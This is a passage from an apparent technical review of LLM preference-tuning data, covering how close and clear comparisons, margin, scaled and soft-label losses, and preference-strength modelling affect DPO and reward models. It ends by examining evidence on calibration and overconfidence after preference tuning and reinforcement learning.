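| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 16.8% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 10.0% | 10.2% |

Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but Llama 3 got worse on Arena-Hard, another test in which an AI judge compares answers. Much of the gain on the raw AlpacaEval score seems to come from sorting and filtering. Gao and colleagues' method, which discards the hard half of the data, reached 30.4% on AlpacaEval.

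The best evidence for keeping the close pairs comes from comparing three ways to finish the same run. The researchers trained with DPO on the clearer pairs, then either stopped, continued with DPO on the close pairs, or switched to SFT. Switching to SFT gave a notably higher length-corrected win rate than stopping, but the raw win rate changed little. This suggests that SFT mostly made answers shorter, and the researchers say it counteracts DPO's tendency towards long responses.

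Several other tests show how narrow the benefit is:

- Raising the threshold from half a point to 1 point cut Llama 3's length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5 points, with about half of the pairs going to SFT, it was 3.8%, almost exactly where the model had started.
- Using SFT on every chosen response, with no DPO at all, left both Llama 3 and Mistral with win rates below 3%.
- Swapping the closest tenth of pairs with the next closest, so that DPO used the former and SFT the latter, reduced the length-corrected win rate to 8.7%. That is slightly below ordinary DPO.
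- Measuring closeness by a reward model's scores instead of the original ratings gave 7.1%.

The swap suggests that it matters which pairs go to which method, though it changed both stages at once. SFT on the chosen response also doesn't use the comparison, so if two responses are almost equally good, imitating the rejected one might work about as well. The experiment therefore shows that the text in close pairs can be useful, but not that the model learns anything from a slight preference between two texts. Training the final stage on the rejected responses instead would test whether the preference matters.

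### Close in wording but clear in quality

A pair can also be close when its two texts are nearly the same. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, created such pairs. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer a prompt and asked GPT-4-turbo to improve the answer while changing as little as possible. They then used the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

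In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The original answer says at one point that two are in Paris, and the revision corrects this to three while keeping the same outline. Almost any careful judge would prefer the correct count, so the pair is a clear comparison by the definition used here, even though the two texts share much of their wording. In the necklace example, the two answers look nothing alike, but judges split evenly. Pang and colleagues found that UltraFeedback pairs with similar ratings tended to be further apart in meaning than pairs with different ratings.

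The argument for revisions is that they leave fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn. To test it, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. In two of them, GPT-4-turbo or GPT-4 judged pairs of independently written responses. In the third, the chosen response was always one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO and several alternatives, including APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

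| Training pairs | Shared words | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and revision | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Two responses from Llama, judged | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Two responses from other models, judged | 18% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Llama's response and GPT-4-turbo's own | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The gains are in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, and each is the best of 18 checkpoints. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both the first and last rows, so the large difference between those rows must come from how it wrote the responses. Scores rose when it revised the model's own answer and fell when it replaced that answer.

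With DPO, however, the revisions did worse than the judged Llama pairs, although the two were about equal on a later version of the test (5.05 against 5.20). Pairs with similar wording may therefore need a training method that stops the chosen response from becoming less likely, which fits Pang and colleagues' account of displacement.

These results are a good reason to control what differs between two responses, but they don't support keeping weak preferences. Some revisions may produce weak preferences by accident. For example, the restaurant revision also adds a remark on Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", and a judge who saw only that change might call it padding.

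### The same pair can help one model and hurt another

So far, "hard" has sometimes meant hard for people and sometimes hard for a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a pair's value depends on the model being trained. They estimate this value by comparing the direction training on the pair would push the model with the direction that would most reduce the model's loss on a separate validation set. The more closely the two directions align, the higher the pair's influence.

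They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs in this way for two small models and continued training the models on the lowest, middle or highest third. The lowest third increased the loss on test pairs. The highest third reduced it at first, but then the models overfitted, as Wang and colleagues' reward model did on the strongest tenth of HH-RLHF. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The researchers attribute this to noise in the validation labels, so a pair that matches them extremely well isn't necessarily a good one.

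Computing influence exactly for these 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a model with 1 billion parameters, so the researchers developed an approximation that took five minutes. The approximation selects pairs with middling values on two measures, one of which is the model's own implicit reward gap. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the selected pairs, which were 64% of the data, beat the SFT model on 87.1% of AlpacaEval questions. It beat the SFT model on 78.4% when trained on the full data and on 61.2% when trained on the discarded pairs. The discarded pairs were much less useful, but still better than no preference training on that test.

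The selections overlapped more for models from the same family than for models from different families. Filtering by GPT-4's scores, which gives every model the same pairs, raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 78.4% to 81.1% but left Qwen3-8B's unchanged at 63.8%.

The pairs that people find hard to judge are not always the ones that are hard for a model to learn, which complicates any rule based on human votes. A small model may be unable to tell a correct proof from one with a subtle error, even if every expert agrees on which is better. The same model could easily learn to add a remark about kneading to answers about bread if annotators favoured such remarks slightly but consistently.

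### Whether close labels can be trusted

None of this makes the labels on close pairs more reliable. According to Gooding and Mansoor, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest summary comparisons and about 65% on the hardest, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons. Some of the original disagreement must have come from details that one judge noticed and another missed, although people may also have given way to their colleagues.

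Discussion is too slow for a large dataset, and voting helps less. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement in the summary data from 72% to 77%. If the true preference is 65/35, a majority of three annotators picks the more popular response 72% of the time. At 55/45 they pick it only 57% of the time, and it would take about 270 annotators to reach 95%. Extra votes can therefore make the labels for moderately close comparisons more reliable, but they help little with near-ties.

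When two responses are nearly tied, it may be better not to pick a winner. When Pang and colleagues used DPO on 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings, Llama 3's length-corrected win rate fell from 3.7% to between 2.7% and 2.9%. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) reports that reward models trained on a total of 32,768 examples did better when some of the examples were pairs labelled as ties than when there were no ties. Dropping the tied pairs would have left less data and, according to the paper, produced an even worse model.

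## The case for recording strength and using it in training

Some people want to train only on clear comparisons, while others want to keep close ones too. They disagree because ordinary training uses the same kind of label for every pair, whether the preference is strong or slight. A third view is that training should use preference strength rather than discard it. If annotators report that a response is only slightly better, developers can keep the pair and use a loss that accounts for how small the preference is. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) concludes that for Bradley-Terry reward models "the magnitude of preference strength should be adequately modelled".

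According to Lambert, developers usually reduce graded comparisons to a chosen and a rejected response, and using preference strength in training "has not converged as a standard practice".

### Three ways to put strength into the loss

Suppose an annotator grades the clear bread-dough pair "much better" and the close one "slightly better". The plain loss is −ln σ(g) for both pairs, where g is the reward gap. Three common methods make the loss depend on the grade.

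A margin term subtracts a number m from the gap g, so the loss becomes −ln σ(g − m). If m is 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", a "much better" pair needs a gap two points wider than a "slightly better" pair to reach the same loss.

A scaled loss instead multiplies the logarithm by m, giving −m ln σ(g). With the same values of m, this is like including the clear pair three times and the close pair once.

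A soft label assigns a probability p that the chosen response is better, instead of treating this as certain. The loss becomes −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln σ(−g). Setting p to 0.6 for the close pair has the same effect as 60 labels for the chosen response and 40 against it. For the clear pair, p might be 0.95.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart, scaled so that every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the start of DPO.

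| Loss | Close pair, gap 0 | Clear pair, gap 0 | Close pair, gap 3 | Clear pair, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin (1 and 3) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Scaled (1 and 3) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Soft label (0.6 and 0.95) | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.35 | about 0 |

The margin term pushes harder than the plain loss on both pairs, and its main effect is to keep training on the clear pair for longer. The scaled loss triples the push on the clear pair and does not change the push on the close pair. Only the soft label weakens the push on the close pair and gives a single comparison a finite end point. Its push reaches zero at a gap of 0.41 for the close pair and 2.94 for the clear one, and reverses at larger gaps.

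Even a correct soft label doesn't make a language model produce the two responses in the proportions the label gives, because a low β magnifies the preference.

The losses also treat disagreement differently. Suppose 95 of 100 judges prefer A to B and all 100 use the top grade. The plain loss recovers the 95% preference. Adding a margin of 3 widens the score gap to about 5.9, which predicts that 99.7% of judges would prefer A. The scaled loss still gives 95%, but only because everyone used the same grade. If 60 judges found A slightly better and 40 found B much better, the labels for B would have a total weight of 120 against 60 for A, and the model would learn to prefer B. This suits a developer who wants strong preferences to count for more, but not one who wants the response most people prefer.

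### Meta adds a margin and then drops it

Meta tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which the model agreed with the annotator.

| Margins, strongest grade to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
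| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Either set of margins raised the average by about half a point, with the largest gain on the clearest pairs. The larger margins did slightly worse than the smaller ones on the weakest grade, but the 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The margins also pushed scores towards very high or very low values, forming two clusters, and larger margins had a stronger effect. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a margin widens the score gap for the same underlying preference. Meta's researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift and recommended more work on calibrating rewards. They rescaled the scores before reinforcement learning, which corrects an overall stretch but leaves the two clusters.

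Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, it saw diminishing improvements after scaling. That would make sense if a reward model with enough data can infer preference strength from many similar pairs. But Meta also trained the Llama 3 reward model only on pairs with the top two grades, which left much less variation in strength for a margin to capture. The removal is therefore weak evidence about whether a margin helps on datasets that keep their close comparisons.

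### Three losses on the same data

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the losses. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model on HelpSteer2-Preference with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. In the benchmark's "Chat-Hard" category, the model must distinguish a great answer from a good one.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
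|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

They repeated the test with a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. Its overall score was 93.0 before the extra training. Afterwards it was 92.7 with the plain loss, 93.0 with the margin and 93.7 with the scaled loss.

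The researchers think the margin loss does worse because it penalises correct predictions. If the annotator said "much better" and the model puts the better response ahead by 1 point, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead puts the worse response ahead by 3 points, the scaled loss is higher, at 9.15 against 6.00. They also expect labelling errors to affect the scaled loss less, since most errors occur on slight preferences, which it weights least.

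The advantage is modest, and there are reasons to discount it. Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate and final checkpoint for each loss by its RewardBench score, so they compared the models on the same test they had used to select them. The plain loss also did best on reasoning. When they used the same three losses in DPO, the results were almost tied, with length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 40.4% for plain, 41.1% for margin and 41.0% for scaled, and standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, all three scored about 53%, below the starting model's 55.7%.

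This experiment did not use every pair either. NVIDIA had already removed roughly 30% of them because the annotators disagreed too widely or had no overall preference. When the researchers put back the pairs with the widest disagreement, about 10% of the data, the best score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. In that setup, removing those pairs improved the best score as much as switching from the plain loss to the scaled one.

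### Who chooses the numbers

A "much better" grade doesn't establish that a pair should count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that developers choose margins, weights and soft labels by intuition and must choose them again whenever the grades change. A typical set of soft labels for four grades is 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, but an annotator's "better" may not correspond to a probability of 85%.

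An alternative is to learn the reward gap at which each grade begins. The model assumes that an annotator perceives the gap between two responses with some random error and reports the grade whose range contains the perceived gap. Suppose training finds that "better" begins at a gap of 1 and "much better" at 3. For a true gap of 2, the annotator would say "better" 46% of the time and "much better" 27% of the time. In the remaining 27%, they would give a weaker grade or choose the other response. Training adjusts the boundaries and the rewards together to make the recorded grades as likely as possible.

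Afsharrad and colleagues report that this method matches or beats the hand-set losses on several benchmarks, and that the model predicts strength to within one grade about 85% of the time. That test is lenient, since predicting "better" counts as correct when the label is "much better". They also prove that if the model can fit every grade in the training data, no finite solution minimises the loss, because scaling up the rewards and boundaries together keeps lowering it. The method therefore needs regularisation, just as DPO does on unanimous labels.

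*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's own confidence, which avoids the cost of collecting human grades. But if the model is confident in the wrong preference for a pair, it will set a large margin in the wrong direction.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) raises a different objection, that soft labels can make a model match the split among judges too closely. Matching the split suits a model that predicts preferences, but a model that writes responses should favour the better one. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, much of the training data came from a low-reward region. The soft-label method reproduced the preferences accurately, but its most likely action was a poor one. Plain DPO moved towards the better actions.

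The proposed remedy multiplies the implicit reward gap by 2p − 1 before applying the usual DPO loss. At the start of training, this gives the same push as an ordinary soft label, 0.10 when p is 0.6 and 0.45 when it is 0.95. Later, an ordinary soft label narrows the gap for the pair with p = 0.6 once it passes 0.41, while the new loss keeps widening it slowly. The drawback is that the gap no longer has a finite target. In tests with labels simulated by Google's PaLM 2-L, the new loss did better, especially when most preferences were moderate.

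### Ranking preferences instead of grading them

Annotators may be better at ranking their preferences by strength than at rating each one numerically. ResponseRank, the method from Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the ranking. It groups comparisons, for instance by annotator, and ranks those within each group from strongest preference to weakest. When comparisons are grouped by annotator, a person who calls everything "much better" has no more influence than a more reserved one.

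The loss rewards the model for giving stronger preferences wider gaps. Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the model gives the stronger one a gap of 3 and the weaker one a gap of 0.4. The method assigns the correct ranking a probability of 53%. Swapping the gaps would lower that probability to 6% but leave the plain loss unchanged. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to the plain loss.

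Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, training each version 30 times on different splits of the data. Ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. The model also needed about 30% fewer pairs to match one trained with the plain loss. Ranking pairs by the annotators' stated strength of preference raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Response time did poorly, perhaps because annotators spent much of that time filling in other parts of the form.

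The weak result for stated strength is some evidence against asking annotators to record it, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that self-reports are noisy and that MultiPref has only two grades, "slight" and "clear", which leaves few useful rankings. Using agreement between annotators succeeded, but pairs on which annotators agree also have more reliable labels, so the gain may come partly from relying more on those labels rather than from learning strength. Measuring agreement also requires several judgements per pair, and most datasets have only one.

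Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask a judge directly which of two preferences is stronger. They then use the model's current gap on the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger pair. If the gap on the close bread-dough pair is 0.4, the margin for the clear pair is also 0.4, and it rises if that gap grows.

The researchers tested two ways of choosing which pairs to compare. "Balanced" sampling always matches each pair with weaker ones, so the model trains on every pair equally often. Random sampling matches pairs at random, so pairs with a clear preference win more matches and get more training. They determined the winners from UltraFeedback's scores and trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO. The win rates in the middle column are based on a larger reward model's judgements.

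| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | not applicable | 11.7% |
| Margin from UltraFeedback scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Scaled by UltraFeedback scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Strength comparisons, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Strength comparisons, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

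Balanced sampling was by far the best at predicting preferences, but random sampling was the best at producing good responses. Chittepu and colleagues found that balanced sampling improved accuracy on close pairs but reduced it on clear ones, and they suspect that it overfitted to noisy labels. A reward model's overall accuracy can therefore improve while the responses it scores highest get worse. The scaled loss also did worse than the margin loss in this study, whereas it did better in HelpSteer2-Preference.

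The case for random sampling is similar to the case for clear comparisons. The method trains only on the stronger pair in each match, so a pair stronger than 90% of the dataset gets about nine times as much training as one stronger than only 10%. Favouring clear pairs can't fully explain the method's gain, since the scaled loss also favours them and produced a much smaller gain.

With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and only 5,000 preferences, random sampling again had the highest win rate against plain DPO, at 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins from the scores. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was within the margin of error. No people made the comparisons in these tests. Someone deciding whether the bread preference is stronger than the necklace one has to read two prompts and four responses, and may not find this easier than choosing a grade.

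### A different scale for each prompt

A gap of 2 may be easy to reach on a factual question and unrealistic on a vague one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, from September 2026, therefore combines a margin based on the annotator's grade with a scale q for each prompt. In its main version, the loss is −ln σ((g − m)/q), where g is the gap and m is the margin. When the gap equals the margin, a larger q weakens the push to widen the gap, from 0.5 when q is 1 to 0.25 when q is 2.

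Most prompts have only one comparison, which is too few to estimate q separately for each prompt. The researchers trained five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measured their gaps on the remaining fifth. They then trained a small network to predict q from the prompt. It predicts larger values where the gaps tended to fall short of the margin. The best version of the method also divides each response's implicit reward by its length.

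The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on HelpSteer3. A reward model compared its responses with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts.

| Method | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|
| Margin only | 54.8% |
| Margin and learned scale | 55.8% |
| Margin and length correction | 56.6% |
| Margin, learned scale and length correction | 65.3% |
| SimPO, which corrects for length but ignores grades | 58.9% |

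The margin alone helped only a little, and with a 1-billion-parameter model its win rate was 50.6%, no better than chance. SimPO did better than the margin with or without a length correction, although it used no information about strength. The full method's lead was much larger and also appeared on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the method won 21.6% of the time against 16.4% for DPO. But these results come from one training run per method, and the full method needs five extra models. The researchers also acknowledge that the learned scale may reflect the auxiliary models' mistakes as well as real uncertainty.

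### When the grade is wrong

Any of these losses that uses human grades can turn a misreported grade into a training error. Suppose judges would really split 60/40 over a pair, but the only annotator who saw it wrote "much better". A score gap of 0.41 is correct for a 60/40 preference, but at that gap the plain loss still pushes the scores apart with a weight of 0.40. A margin of 3 raises this weight to 0.93, and a scaled loss raises it to 1.20. A soft label of 0.95 lowers it to 0.35.

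Soft labels are therefore safer when annotators exaggerate. They always push towards the chosen response more weakly than the plain loss does, so an inflated grade does no more harm than ignoring strength would. They are riskier when annotators understate. If a cautious annotator gave a correct answer a target of only 0.6 against a false one, training would shrink any gap above 0.41. A margin or scaled loss with the values used here would never push towards the chosen response more weakly than the plain loss.

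Annotators also use scales differently. Under the scaled loss, someone who calls every win "much better" has three times the influence of someone who calls every win "slightly better", even if their preferences are equally strong. Averaging several people's grades reduces the problem. Ranking each annotator's grades separately avoids it, but only works if the dataset records who made each judgement.

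The usual soft labels are probably also too confident. If a person preferred one response 95% of the time, they would give the same answer on two occasions about 90% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested people after three days and found them much less consistent than that. In Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model labels the comparisons, Anthropic limited how confident some of the labels could be.

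A grade from one person also can't show that other people disagree. If a dataset kept only one judgement on the necklace pair, all three losses would treat it as a clear comparison, and the annotator would have reported their preference accurately.

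## Does the mix make models overconfident?

Preference tuning could make a model overconfident by sharpening its probabilities or by changing its tone. If the labels overstate the strength of preferences, for example by recording a 55/45 split as certain, training may push the model to put nearly all its probability on one response. It may then do the same on questions where it should be unsure. The model's tone can change when judges mark down expressions of doubt. If they prefer "The capital is Canberra" to "I think the capital is Canberra", the model learns to drop "I think", whether or not it knows the answer.

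The mix of clear and close comparisons matters mainly for sharpening, because a single label overstates a close preference far more than a clear one. Judges could dislike doubt just as much whether a dataset's pairs are clear or close.

### Measuring confidence

A language model can show confidence in at least three ways, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). It assigns a probability to its answer, it can state a number when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and it can hedge or decline to answer. The same model may be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another, so a study of probabilities is weak evidence about how confident a model sounds.

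Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 30 percentage points. The error shrinks if an overconfident model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence stays the same. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, and assigning confidence at random gives about 0.5.

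Developers rarely publish either figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included calibration results, which showed that post-training had made calibration worse. Most of the other evidence comes from small open models.

### When labels overstate strength

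In theory, overstated labels could do a lot of damage. Azar and colleagues showed that DPO has no finite end point for a preference that looks unanimous, and Xu and Kankanhalli found that strong preferences can shift a model's choices between options that were never compared in the data.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) comes closest to a direct test. A language model read two responses and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one, and picked A or B. Anthropic used the probabilities the model gave the two letters as soft labels, which produced much better results than hard labels of 0 or 1. If the hard labels were the soft ones rounded, both sets had the same pairs and winners and differed only in preference strength.

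Anthropic then had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. The model usually named a winner at the end of its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Models trained on these labels "would learn to output more extreme responses". Limiting the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more, so Anthropic used the narrower range for its main results.

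"Extreme" here doesn't mean factually overconfident. The labels covered only harmlessness, and Anthropic judged the effect of different labels qualitatively. The faults it describes in overtrained models are harsh replies to harmful prompts and stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The paper plots calibration for the feedback model's labels, not for the trained model's answers.

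Limiting the labels doesn't restore the true strengths either. If nearly every label is close to 0% or 100%, nearly every label becomes 40% or 60%, so a flagrant difference and a trivial one still get the same label. The limits do make every preference weaker. A 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a 60% label to a gap of 0.41. Shrinking every gap that much has the same effect as making β about 11 times as large, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. The reward model also learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, which Anthropic didn't limit, so the limits probably gave harmlessness less influence relative to helpfulness. Either change could make replies less harsh without affecting confidence.

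Classification tests this more directly, because the label and the prediction concern the same thing. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared classifiers trained on the full spread of annotators' answers with classifiers trained on a single answer per item. The single-answer classifiers put nearly all their probability on one option even where annotators disagreed. On a set of difficult images, both kinds were right about 78% of the time, but the single-answer classifiers' predictions diverged more from the annotators' answers (0.60, compared with 0.41 for classifiers trained on the full spread).

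Some of that benefit could come from correcting mistakes, since new annotators may favour a different answer from the original label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) used images of handwritten digits to separate the effect of these corrections from the effect of recording annotators' uncertainty. Recording the uncertainty still improved calibration on difficult items.

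Preference labels are less closely tied to confidence. A 55/45 label records how judges divide between two texts, not how likely either text is to be true. Suppose two responses give the same correct date for a battle, one in a sentence and the other in a paragraph. An overstated label might teach the model to give the one-sentence response almost every time, but it has no obvious effect on the probability the model assigns to the date.

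*TUR-DPO* (2026) tries to apply the idea to DPO by giving uncertain pairs less weight. It reports lower calibration error than plain DPO, with the largest gains where confidence was highest. But the method also takes account of how the model's reasoning is structured, so the weighting may not explain the improvement. The confidence figures in the test also come from a verifier and an AI judge, so they are poor evidence of the model's own confidence.

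### Calibration before and after preference tuning

Base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and preference-tuned models are not. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to what they call preference collapse, in which the chosen response's share of the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses is larger than the share of people who prefer it. At a low β, this can happen even with perfect labels. For example, a response that 55% of people prefer can get 88% of the combined probability. The researchers argue that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

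The preference-tuned models in the study had calibration errors of 14.2 to 20.1 points. Fine-tuning them further on questions with known answers cut this to between 2.4 and 6.5 points. The errors are therefore large, but developers can correct much of them without changing the preference data. This result doesn't show what caused the errors, because the extra fine-tuning didn't change the labels, β or the mix of pairs.

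Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared training methods more directly by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and favours those that score above their average. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
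| Before this training | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, yet calibration error fell after both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without making the model less confident. That could explain most of the fall, since DPO raised accuracy by 3.1 points and reduced calibration error by 4.6. The only average that got worse was AUROC after DPO, which fell slightly. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so much of the loss of reliability may have happened earlier.

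SFT may have done better because its loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to how often that answer is right in the training data. DPO's loss depends only on how much the chosen response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, so minimising it doesn't push the model to match those frequencies.

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used DPO to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on school maths problems. One learned to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones, and the other learned to prefer accurate PASS or FAIL verdicts on a proposed answer over inaccurate ones. Before training, the model flagged 67.8% of its own wrong answers. Afterwards, the version trained on solutions flagged 44.7% and the version trained on verdicts flagged 46.3%.

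These percentages rest on few errors. The counts below follow from the published rates and the number of problems in each test.

| | Original model | Trained on solutions | Trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 350 | 350 | 250 |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| Correct answers flagged | 39 | 31 | 9 |

For the version trained on solutions, a rough 95% interval for the drop is 5 to 42 percentage points. The drop is probably real, but it doesn't clearly show overconfidence. The original model flagged too many answers, 79 when only 59 were wrong. After training on solutions, the model flagged 52 answers, close to the 47 that were wrong, but a smaller share of the answers it flagged were wrong. Only the version trained on verdicts flagged fewer answers than it got wrong (28 against 41).

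Nikazad and Ramanujan read the result as a rise in confidence and suggest three explanations. DPO may make outputs less varied and so increase the model's confidence in those it favours. The model may also have learned to treat answers as correct because every chosen response in training was correct. A low temperature may have amplified the effect, although it can't be the whole cause if they tested the original model at the same setting. Another possibility is that training removed the mistakes that were easiest to spot, but that wouldn't explain why the number of unflagged mistakes rose from 19 to 26.

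If these models did become overconfident, overstated labels are unlikely to be the cause. Every pair compared a correct item with an incorrect one, so near-certain labels were accurate.

### Overconfidence without preference pairs

Training can also produce overconfidence without preference pairs. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a question, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, its probabilities are calibrated, but it is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always giving the more likely answer raises its accuracy to 60%. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, which is 40 points above its chance of being right.

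Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems that have verifiable answers. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Its calibration error, measured using only the groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points.

There is a proposed proof that training for accuracy must end with all the probability on a single correct solution. This conclusion is too strong, because spreading the probability over several correct solutions would earn the same reward. Still, rewarding only correctness does nothing to preserve the model's uncertainty.

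Their remedy resembles the use of soft labels for preferences. The model states its confidence after answering, and training rewards that confidence separately from the answer. Part of the reward depends on how close the stated confidence is to the share of correct answers in a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model solves a problem 70% of the time. If the penalty is the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the result of one attempt (0 or 1), the average penalty is lowest when the model always states 100%. If the penalty uses the group's success rate instead, it is lowest at 70%.

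With this method, the average calibration error on five maths benchmarks was 12.8 points, compared with 43.5 for the original model, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary GRPO. Graded targets can therefore reduce overconfidence when they measure how often the model is right, but a grade for how much a judge prefers one response doesn't measure that.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO left models overconfident, while SFT calibrated them much better. It attributes the overconfidence to the starting model's sampled answers, which didn't vary enough in confidence. Reinforcement learning can only make existing kinds of answer more common, and none of them were well calibrated.

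These results matter more now that many training recipes consist mainly of reinforcement learning for reasoning. That stage could cause most of a current model's overconfidence, whatever the mix in its preference data.

### When judges mark down doubt

Annotators' dislike of doubt could change a model's tone even if every label has the right strength. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted phrases that express doubt or certainty in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. Phrases of doubt appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators therefore tended to reject hedged texts but didn't favour emphatic ones, so plain statements did best.

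A model that merely stops hedging will seem more certain to its users, because people take plain statements as confident. In another of the study's experiments, people saw the start of an AI's answer to a difficult question about a capital city and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the AI hedged.

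The difference in the datasets is small, and the counts don't control for content, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were vague or wrong. An OpenAssistant reward model trained on these datasets showed a much larger difference. It gave average scores of 4.03 to plain replies about capital cities, 0.82 to emphatic ones and −1.86 to hedged ones.

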